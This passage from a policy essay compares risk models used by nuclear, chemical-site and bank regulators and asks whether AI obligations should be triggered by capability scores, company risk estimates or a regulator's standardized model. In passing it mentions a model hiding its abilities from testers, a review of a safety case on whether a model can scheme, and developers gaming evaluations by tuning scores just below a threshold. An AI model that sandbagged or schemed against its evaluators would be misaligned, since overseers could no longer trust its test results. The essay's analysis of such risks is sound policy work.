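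The NRC says it uses reviews of operating experience, including such events, to improve the SPAR models, for example in how they treat common-cause failures and operators' attempts to recover. Reactors have enough small mishaps to make these reviews useful.

### One program for Dutch chemical sites

The ammonia exercise showed that how the Dutch limits on risk near chemical plants applied depended heavily on who calculated the risk. So in the late 2000s, the government made companies use one program, SAFETI-NL, with one manual from the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment.

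The program and manual specify which accidents to consider, how often each type of equipment fails, how a gas cloud spreads and how many people a given dose kills. The company supplies the quantities, pressures and positions of its tanks and pipes. The local authority can check those facts against the permit and the site, then rerun the program.

This removes most of the disagreement between consultants, but their estimates can still be wrong. The standard rate for the sudden, complete failure of a pressurised tank is 5 in 10 million per year. That is the lowest estimate any team in the ammonia exercise made for a ruptured pressurised tank, and the highest was 26 times as large. If all the teams had used the standard rate, they would have agreed on the most optimistic figure.

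Many of the standard failure rates are based on data from the 1970s and early 1980s. They are also averages, so a site with excellent maintenance gets the same rate as a careless one. A company can lower its calculated risk by moving a tank or storing less, but gets little credit for maintaining the tank better.

A standard manual can also fit a new technology poorly. In the hydrogen station exercise that Ham and colleagues ran, the Dutch team took its ignition probabilities from the Purple Book, an earlier Dutch manual, and so assumed that every leak would ignite, 20% immediately and 80% after a delay. A Norwegian team estimated a 40% to 60% chance that an outdoor leak would not ignite. Both teams calculated a relatively high risk to the public, probably in part because their programs did not account for how quickly hydrogen rises.

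### Why bank regulators added a floor

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under international rules agreed in 2004, large banks could use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed. Regulators fixed the formula, and the banks estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much they would lose if it did. Supervisors had to approve the models and could compare their predictions with the banks' records.

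That comparison works well for credit cards, where defaults are common, but poorly for loans to governments, other banks and large companies, which seldom default. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, asked 32 banks to assess the same set of hypothetical borrowers of these kinds. It found that differences between the banks' models could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. Banks also benefit from optimistic models, because holding less capital usually raises shareholders' returns.

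In 2017 the Committee agreed on a floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) can't total less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If a bank's models give $60 billion and the standard formula gives $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. With a 10% capital requirement, it needs $7.25 billion of capital instead of $6 billion. The European Union is phasing the floor in between 2025 and 2030.

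The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, and a supervisor can check it using the bank's loan data and a published formula. The floor doesn't make the banks' models agree or show which is right.

Standard formulas can also be wrong. EU rules let banks treat euro-area government bonds as risk-free, so banks needed no capital to cover a Greek default. In 2012, private investors in Greek bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value. Banks could badly underestimate this risk without understating their own estimates, because the official risk weight was zero.

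### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The Federal Reserve goes further and runs the models itself. Each year it invents a severe recession and estimates how much capital the largest US banks would lose in it. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models, which project income, loan losses and trading losses over nine quarters. The models keep the size of a bank's balance sheet constant, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending.

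The Fed sets the hypothetical recession and the models, and the banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments. Supervisors can check those data against the banks' books. One of the Fed's principles is that its projections should be independent of the banks' own.

The stress test result sets a requirement called the stress capital buffer. If a bank's main capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to a low of 9% in the test, and the bank plans to pay a year's dividends worth 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5% (12 − 9 + 0.5). The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. This is another case where a regulator's risk model determines an obligation.

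For years the Fed published the general structure of its models and their main variables but not the full equations, so banks couldn't predict their requirements well. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Banks could ask for reconsideration, and Goldman Sachs won a small reduction in 2024, but it had to argue about a model it couldn't fully see.

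The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would change its stress tests, and bank trade groups sued it the same month. They argued that a model that sets binding capital requirements should go through the same public comment process as other regulations, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. This is a serious objection to any secret risk model, because a company can't show that an equation is wrong without knowing what it is.

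In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models' equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite comments each year on the recession scenario and any material changes to the models. It expected outside experts to find mistakes and banks to plan better. It also identified two drawbacks: slower adaptation and "model monoculture", in which the whole system comes to rely on one model.

Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led the Fed's bank supervision, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that banks would move into riskier assets whose risk the published models underestimated, or briefly adjust their balance sheets and hedges to look safer. He also argued that banks would comment only on the parts of a model that were too strict, which would gradually lower capital requirements, and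 that the Fed couldn't undo publication if it proved to be a mistake.

Barr thought the drift had already begun. Proposed changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have an incentive to make those estimates more optimistic.

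The transition also showed how public review can delay updates to a model. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels". The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the 2026 test used largely unchanged models.

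The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. Starting in 2028, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years, and it expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, said the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it to look for weaknesses instead. Barr had also suggested separating the test from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive.

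### A standardized risk model for AI

An AI regulator could combine features of all four systems. Auditors would supply the capability score, and the regulator would supply everything else. For a particular kind of cyberattack, the model might work like this:

1. The regulator specifies a test of 100 tasks, including the scaffold, the limits on computing and the number of runs. An auditor runs it with the model's safeguards off.
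2. A published table converts the score into the chance that an attacker with access to the model succeeds.
3. The regulator sets the number of actors and how many attacks each attempts per year, partly from classified intelligence. It also defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe.
4. The regulator multiplies actors, attempts and success, and subtracts the same calculation for a world without the model.
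5. If the increase exceeds the threshold, the company has to add safeguards.

The table in step 2 does the same job as the link between benchmarks and attack success in Murray and colleagues' method. But here the regulator would choose one official set of values, and every company would have to use it.

Suppose the regulator believes that there are 100 actors, each of whom makes 0.02 attempts a year (one every 50 years). That makes two attempts a year in total. Without the AI model, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.001. The company's model scores 65, for which the table gives a probability of 0.004. The increase is

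100 × 0.02 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 0.006 catastrophes per year

or about one every 170 years. If the threshold is 0.005, the company has to add safeguards. If there are only 30 actors, the increase is 0.0018 and the company has no new obligation.

The same calculation for the whole invented table gives these results:

| Audited score | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Added catastrophes per year, 100 actors | Added catastrophes per year, 30 actors |
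|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 59 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| 60 to 79 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.0018 |
| 80 or more | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.0054 |

With 100 actors, any model that scores at least 60 is above the risk threshold, while with 30 actors a model has to score at least 80. Once the regulator has fixed every parameter except the model's score, the risk threshold is in effect a capability threshold, and the official number of actors determines its level.

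With enough repeat runs, auditors' scores should now differ by only a few points, so they would disagree only about models that scored close to 40, 60 or 80. Anyone could check the arithmetic, but no auditor can count the people who would attempt such an attack, and for the model that scored 65, the outcome changes when that number passes 83. The success probabilities are uncertain too. If the true chance without AI were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the increase with 100 actors would be 0.004, and the same model would be below the threshold.

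The standardized model is still more useful than a bare score threshold in some ways. The regulator has to explain why the line is at 60, and can move it when new intelligence changes the estimated number of actors. The model could also account for how a company releases its AI. If a company admitted only vetted customers, and the regulator accepted that this left 10 actors with access, the increase would be 0.0006. The company would then have to prove that its vetting worked, which an auditor could test by trying to gain access.

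A risk model owned by the regulator also applies equally to rivals. If its figure for the number of actors is wrong, the same error affects every company's estimate, and an AI model that scores 85 still has a higher estimate than one that scores 65. A laboratory could check whether a competitor faced the same obligation from only the competitor's audited score and how it released its AI model.

A less confident regulator could copy the bank floor. Companies could submit their own risk estimates, but these would count only if they were at least 72.5% of the official one. In the example, the lowest estimate the company could use would be 0.00435, which is below the threshold of 0.005. A company could therefore use its own estimate to get below the threshold in close cases, but not if the official estimate were above about 0.0069.

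### One mistake shared by everyone

If all companies use one official model, they all share its mistakes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the planning zones around hazardous sites itself. It used to assume that the worst realistic accident at a petrol depot was a large pool of burning fuel. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded far more violently than standard methods predicted. The error had affected planning advice near similar depots across the country. The Executive later changed its method for all of them, which would have been harder if each depot had used its own method.

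How much a shared error matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five AI companies make their own estimates, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. All five would miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), but at least one would miss it 67% of the time. If they all relied on an official model with a 10% chance of missing the danger, all five would miss it 10% of the time.

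Simultaneous failure is the worst outcome for banks, because healthy banks can take over much of a failed bank's business. But one dangerous AI model without safeguards may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the official risk model's 10% looks much better than 67%. That comparison depends on the regulator being more accurate than the companies. The companies' errors would probably be correlated anyway, because they share an incentive to underestimate risk.

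A regulator can reduce the danger by keeping other models in use. American reactor owners maintain their own PRAs, and the largest US banks have to run their own stress tests alongside the Fed's. A regulator could likewise require AI companies to publish their own estimates and explain any large difference from the official one. Barr expects banks to invest less in their own risk management as the official test becomes more routine, so the regulator would have to check that the companies had done serious work on their estimates and not copied its own.

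### Publish the model or keep it secret?

An AI company could exploit a published table by training a model until it scored 59, then improving only equally dangerous abilities that the test didn't measure. Like a bank tidying its balance sheet before the test date, it could also submit its weakest version for the audit and release a stronger update a month later.

To make that last trick harder, the Fed proposed choosing the date on which it applies a market shock to banks' trading positions from a whole year instead of five months. An AI regulator could similarly retest released models without notice. It could also publish the table but keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. A company that knows the threshold is 60 but doesn't know the tasks has fewer ways to cheat, though it could still estimate its score with its own tests.

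Publication would also give companies specific figures to lobby against. Suppose they challenge the figure of 100 actors at each annual review, and the regulator cuts it by 10% each time. After two reviews the official number is 81, and the model that scored 65 is no longer above the threshold (81 × 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.00486). Few people would have a commercial reason to argue for a higher number. The regulator could pay an independent group to argue that each parameter was too low, and require evidence of the same quality for changes in either direction.

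If the regulator kept its estimate of yearly attempts secret, a company would have even less chance than the banks had to contest obligations that depended on classified intelligence. The estimate would also be hard to hide. If the regulator published the increase of 0.006, anyone with the table could divide it by 0.003 and learn that the regulator expects two attempts a year. Even if it announced only that the model had crossed the threshold, people could work out that it expects more than 1.67 attempts a year.

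The regulator has little reason to keep its risk estimate secret and could withhold only the evidence. Reviewers with security clearance, including some nominated by the companies, could check whether the evidence supports the estimate. A court might need the same access. For biological weapons, the regulator would also have to keep some of the risk model's structure secret, because a detailed list of the hardest steps could help an attacker decide which one to work on.

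### Models that fall behind

Barr's strongest historical example against a fixed public model is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that financed much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator published the test in detail in a regulation and left its main equations unchanged for years. Both companies were still passing a few months before the government had to take them over in September 2008. According to American Banker, Barr said the tests had become formulaic and failed to capture rising risks.

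The Fed's reforms took 21 months from the first announcement to the final rules, longer than a leading AI model usually stays in the lead. An AI regulator that followed the same procedure for every change would often be applying a table based on outdated models, tests and attack methods.

Measures that suit banks could also do harm when applied to AI. Suppose the regulator averaged a company's results over two years to avoid sudden changes. If last year's model added nothing to the risk and this year's adds 0.006 catastrophes a year, the average is 0.003, which keeps a dangerous jump in capability below the threshold.

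The regulator could update different parts of the risk model at different speeds. It could put the overall structure and the threshold through full public comment, since they should change rarely. Technical staff could revise the success probabilities every few months and take comments afterwards. Each version of the table could also have an expiry date, after which every band would move up to the next probability until the regulator published a new table. Companies would then have a reason to want prompt updates, whereas at present delays mostly benefit them.

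### Who would build it?

The regulator would need people who understand AI models, attackers and risk analysis, and few people know all three. Even the Fed may struggle. Barr doubted that its staff could publish the models, answer comments and run the test each year with existing resources.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for At Power Significance Determination Process* describes how the agency based its first risk notebooks for inspectors on studies that plant owners had submitted, then compared the notebooks' results with those of plant-specific PRAs. This let the NRC start early, but the first versions depended on work by the companies it regulated. An AI regulator that began with the companies' own risk models would inherit their omissions and any optimism in their assumptions. It should at least check the parameters that most affect the results before making the models official.

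In 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Separate lots covered risk modelling and evaluation for areas such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Murray and colleagues designed their method to also apply to the risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice, so its structure could be a starting point for a standardized model.

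The contracts could give the AI Office scenarios, tests and first estimates of the parameters, but they don't make any of these compulsory. Developers that follow the Code still build their own risk models, so the AI Office could use its model to question a developer's estimate but not to replace it. That may be a sensible use for a first version. The NRC used its early event trees to analyse mishaps, and began using risk calculations to colour-code its inspection findings nearly two decades later.

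## Should verifiability decide which quantity triggers obligations?

Regulators have good reason to reject triggers that outsiders can't verify, but they shouldn't choose among the rest by verifiability, because a test score that every team can reproduce may still be a bad guide to danger. On the invented figures used below, a capability score is a better trigger than a company's own risk estimate, and a standardized risk model is slightly better than either.

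The case for letting verifiability decide has three premises:

1. An obligation should depend on a trigger whose crossing outsiders can establish.
2. Outsiders can establish a capability score better than a risk estimate.
3. When two quantities could serve as the trigger, regulators should choose the one that outsiders can establish better.

If all three hold, capability scores should be the trigger.

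### Must outsiders be able to establish a crossing?

Most experts agree that external actors should be able to verify thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and this one had the highest average, 1.56. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a practical test of whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

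The US Navy applies this premise strictly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. SUBSAFE certifies a boat only on facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers still estimate the probability of failures in new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, but they use the estimates to improve the design.

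The Navy's example supports the premise less than it seems to. Engineers can test a hull at a stated pressure, and the result bears directly on whether the boat will flood. The verifiable tests of an AI model bear much less directly on whether it will cause harm. AI also resembles the batteries more than the hull, since it is new and has little history.

A company may also learn that its model is dangerous through evidence outsiders can't check. For example, its engineers might watch an internal model plan a workable attack but be unable to release the files that show it. If only outsiders' findings counted, the company could carry on as before. A duty based on private knowledge does reward companies for not looking, but lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring assessments on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic's policy does with its Risk Reports.

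The first premise therefore holds for obligations that a regulator has to enforce or a rival has to rely on, but it doesn't excuse a company from acting on what it knows.

### Can outsiders establish a score better than an estimate?

Two teams that share a setup usually get scores within a few points of each other, while expert teams' estimates for a single chemical plant differed by factors of tens or hundreds. So the second premise is true of a fixed test but much less true of the thresholds companies use, most of which describe a capability in words.

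Anterola and colleagues give an example from April 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added that the upper threshold, read literally, would cover "many models already". It said this reading missed the risks the policy was about, so an outsider who applied the published words exactly would have reached a different verdict from the company. Anthropic later rewrote the threshold.

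Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that avoids this problem. It uses The Last Ones, the British institute's earlier simulated network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. A model meets the trigger if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a fixed scaffold, 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts set in advance.

To keep one lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. Requiring at least two successes would be a simple fix.

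Even so, a shared test would have made a difference that April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model "High" and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold, so the higher-scoring model triggered no obligations under it. Both models would have crossed the proposed line. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a much harder network on every run, so the line probably no longer separates the leading models. Anterola and colleagues planned for this by proposing higher levels for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into hardened networks.

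Risk estimates are also easier to establish in some cases than in others. In an illustrative calculation in the same work, Anterola and colleagues estimate that publicly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. That figure scales with worldwide damage from cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of the range, the added harm is still about $13.6 billion, far above the $1 billion they use as a reference point. Their other inputs are largely guesses, so the calculation isn't proof, but even if the $67.9 billion estimate were ten times too high, the harm would still exceed $1 billion. For a release limited to vetted customers, the estimate is closer to $1 billion, so whether the harm exceeds the reference point depends on the assumptions.

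Comparisons between models are also easier. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that relative risk can be meaningful even when the absolute probability is uncertain. Such comparisons are useful to a rival developer, but they make a poor trigger for obligations. If every new model were allowed to be 20% riskier than the most dangerous one on sale, ten releases could multiply the risk by about six.

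The experts in the survey rated the problems with risk estimates and evaluation scores about equally. Their average agreement that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a problem was 1.23, compared with 1.21 for the limitations of model evaluations. Respondents from companies were less worried about the limitations of evaluations (0.67) than everyone else (1.46). The experts answered in autumn 2024 and weren't asked to compare the two problems directly, but their answers give little support to the view that scores are less of a problem than risk estimates.

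### The incentive to underestimate

A company that has to stay below a risk threshold benefits from a low estimate, even if no one intends to mislead. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within limits (1.44). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that accepting a manufacturer's own claim of a low failure probability gives a false sense of control. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in the machine's design led people to ignore or discount incidents.

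Companies also have an incentive to understate scores, which they can do by testing their models half-heartedly, but outsiders are more likely to catch an understated score than an understated estimate. Suppose an obligation would cost a company $50 million, and the fine for understating a result is $100 million. If outsiders would detect an understated score 60% of the time and an understated estimate 5% of the time, the expected fine is $60 million for the score and $5 million for the estimate, so the company would save money only by understating the estimate. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter that. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter either kind of understatement.

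This advantage disappears if no outsider reruns the test with real effort. A low score would then also lower the risk estimate, because the score is one of its inputs. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, every risk model would underestimate the risk at once. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter. A regulator who distrusts a company's risk estimate therefore has to start by checking the company's test scores.

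### Should the quantity that is easiest to check win?

If verifiability should decide which quantity triggers obligations, that quantity should be training compute, because a checker has almost nothing to judge except how much computation a company used. But survey respondents agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20), mainly because it is an imperfect proxy. Anyone who accepts that reasoning must reject the third premise and defend capability scores as both easy to check and closely enough related to danger.

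Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung defend capability thresholds in roughly this way. In their proposal, society first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the thresholds that companies test for. Analysts can therefore debate the risk estimate once, in public, when they set the thresholds, instead of each time a company wants to release a model. The thresholds still depend on the quality of that estimate.

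The Frontier Model Forum also favours capability thresholds, as an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds. It concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. Its member companies would have to meet the thresholds and have an interest in a trigger they already know how to handle, but the reasoning is sound.

SaferAI disagrees. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and can't replace its output. Murray and colleagues explain that without measuring risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is sufficient. If the developer of the model that solved 60 hacking tasks adds a filter that stops 90% of attackers, the test can't show whether that is enough. Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss two modest abilities that are dangerous together.

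SaferAI describes one arrangement in which developers would estimate the risk, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. But SaferAI also advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers in its own cyber estimates, so they can't yet serve as the trigger its argument calls for. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) sets out a similar goal and suggests systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails. Such modelling would help with choosing safeguards, but it leaves even more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

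Survey respondents were closer to Koessler and colleagues than to SaferAI. They supported using capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) and letting risk thresholds inform release decisions (1.22). They were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule that would bar any model above a risk threshold. They moderately supported basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.54), though respondents from companies averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70.

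### Adding up the errors

Both sides have a point, and a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. A trigger can go wrong in two ways. Measurement error is the gap between the figure an assessor reports and the figure that a perfect measurement would give. Proxy error is the gap between the danger that a perfect measurement would imply and the true danger. If the two are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

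total error = √(measurement error² + proxy error²)

The table's values are invented. They show typical errors in powers of ten, so 1.0 means a factor of 10 and 0.3 means a factor of 2. Somebody has to convert a score into a level of danger before it can go on this scale.

| Trigger | Measurement error | Proxy error | Total error | Total as a factor | Typical gap between two assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
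| Capability score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Company's or consultant's own estimate | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 10 | 26 |
| Standardized risk model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Someone who cares only about verifiability would look at the last column, where the score is almost 20 times better than the free estimate. Measured by total error, the score is only about twice as good, and the standardized model overtakes it. Nearly all of the score's error arises because it is a weak guide to danger, and rerunning the evaluation won't fix that.

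Some changes would reverse the order:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The score has no measurement error at all | Its total falls only to 0.70, so the order stays the same |
| The free estimate's measurement error falls below 0.68 (a factor of 4.8) | It beats the score |
| The free estimate's measurement error falls below 0.60 (a factor of 4) | It also beats the standardized model |
| The score's proxy error rises above 1.01 (a factor of 10) | The free estimate beats it |
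| The standardized model's proxy error rises above 0.68 (a factor of 4.8) | The score beats it |

The standardized model's proxy error is a factor of 4 in the example, and slightly worse official values would therefore put the model behind the score.

The free estimate may be more useful than it looks. The ammonia exercise roughly indicates its measurement error, because the highest and lowest of six estimates are usually about two and a half standard deviations apart. The typical 150-fold range then implies an error of about 0.86, and the 44-fold range under shared assumptions implies about 0.65. At 0.65, the free estimate would do slightly better than the score. But AI analysts have far less data than chemical engineers, and the range doesn't reflect mistakes that all the teams shared.

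Averaging several teams' estimates helps only if their mistakes differ. With three fully independent teams, the measurement error falls from 1.0 to 0.58 and the total error to 0.61, which is better than either alternative. If half of the squared error is common to every team, for example because they all use the same guess about the number of attackers, adding more teams can't bring the total error below 0.73, and the score is still better.

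Averaging also doesn't remove bias that a company introduces. If the company supplied data that made all three otherwise independent estimates 2.3 times too low, they would lose their advantage over the score.

Measurement and proxy errors may also be related. If they always pointed the same way, they would simply add up, to 1.2 for the free estimate and 0.8 for both the score and the standardized model, so the standardized model would no longer be more accurate than the score.

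Even the trigger with the lowest total error is unreliable. Suppose a model's true danger is three times the limit, and errors follow a bell curve on this scale. The score would miss it 25% of the time, the free estimate 32% and the standardized model 23%. The calculation depends most on the score's proxy error, assumed here to be 0.7, which nobody has measured. It could be large, judging by the trial in which models that had outscored experts on written tests gave novices little clear help in the laboratory.

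### Scores start the process, estimates choose the measures

Other industries rarely rely on one kind of trigger. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine fixed tests with probability estimates. One fixed test in aviation is that an airliner must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is.

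In one combined design for AI, a high score brings a model under scrutiny and a risk estimate then determines which safeguards it needs. The proposal by Anterola and colleagues is similar. Their network test is the trigger, and its justification doesn't depend on their dollar figures. Their harm model indicates how strong the safeguards should be. With their central figures, vetting customers would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion).

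This suits an auditor, who can rerun the network test and then measure how often false identities pass the vetting, how often attackers evade monitoring or take over accounts, and whether customers resell access. But her target is uncertain. The safeguards would have to cut access to 7.4% if worldwide cybercrime damage were at the bottom of its range, and to 0.7% if it were at the top. An auditor who found that they cut access to 3% couldn't tell whether that was enough.

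A regulator gets a clear starting point, though Anterola and colleagues describe their line as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no body can compel these audits for a standard shared by all companies. The argument over low estimates also moves to the second stage, where a company can use a low estimate to win weaker safeguards. The regulator could limit the damage by requiring minimum safeguards for every model that crosses the line. A company can confirm that a competitor has to undergo the process, but not what the competitor will have to do at the end.

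### Either quantity can trigger

A model with a low score never reaches the second stage of that design, even if it is dangerous for reasons the test doesn't cover. A regulator could address this by letting either a high score or a high risk estimate trigger the obligation. The EU has a similar second route, since it can designate models below its compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with American bills.

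Adding a second route catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. For the model that is three times over the limit, the score misses 25% of the time and the free estimate 32%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 8% of the time. But for a model at a third of the limit, at least one gives a false alarm 49% of the time, compared with 25% for the score alone. Requiring both to be high would cut false alarms to 8% but miss the dangerous model 49% of the time. The benefit of two routes would be smaller in practice, because the estimate usually depends on the score.

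The design also needs someone other than the developer to estimate the risk, because a company will seldom publish an estimate that triggers obligations its score did not. If the regulator makes the estimate, it can guard against narrow tests and against companies that train their models to score just under the threshold. But it then has to defend a number that may be wrong by a factor of 10 against a company with a strong incentive to challenge it. An auditor can certify the score but has no clear pass mark for the estimate. Rivals would find this design the least predictable, since they can't tell in advance when the regulator will step in.

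### A crossed score shifts the burden of proof

The third possibility is to presume that a model with a high score is dangerous. The developer must then show that it isn't, usually with a safety case, and until then must add safeguards or withhold the model. Survey respondents supported asking for a safety case once a model crosses a capability threshold (0.97).

Under an ordinary risk threshold, a developer passes if its best estimate is below the limit. If it instead has to show with 95% confidence that the true risk is below the limit, uncertainty counts against it. A free estimate with a total error of 1.02 would have to be about 48 times lower than the limit, while a result from the standardized model would have to be only 11 times lower. This gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence, because narrowing the uncertainty makes the test easier to pass. It also gives the developer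 a reason to overstate its certainty, as the Reactor Safety Study did with its error ranges.

An independent reviewer therefore has to examine the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims of its own). The reviewers considered the argument an excellent example to work with, but found important gaps when they judged it by the rigour needed for a decision to release a model. They attributed these gaps to the state of the field. If one of the better-prepared developers can't yet meet that standard, a strict burden of proof would at first block many models that score above the threshold, including some that defenders could use to repair software.

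An auditor is better placed under this design than under either of the others because she can rerun the score and criticize the argument without producing her own risk estimate. The regulator can refuse a case over one unsupported step, which is easier to defend than a claim that the true risk is 0.3% rather than 0.2%. But the regulator needs enough expertise to recognize a weak argument even when it is long. If the developer's own board decides whether the case succeeds, the developer doesn't really bear the burden of proof.

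A rival can tell from the score when a competitor has to make its case to the regulator, but most of the evidence will be confidential. The rival has to trust the regulator's decision and assume that its own case will be treated the same way. The regulator could make that easier by publishing each model's score, the required safeguards and the step in the argument that decided the outcome.
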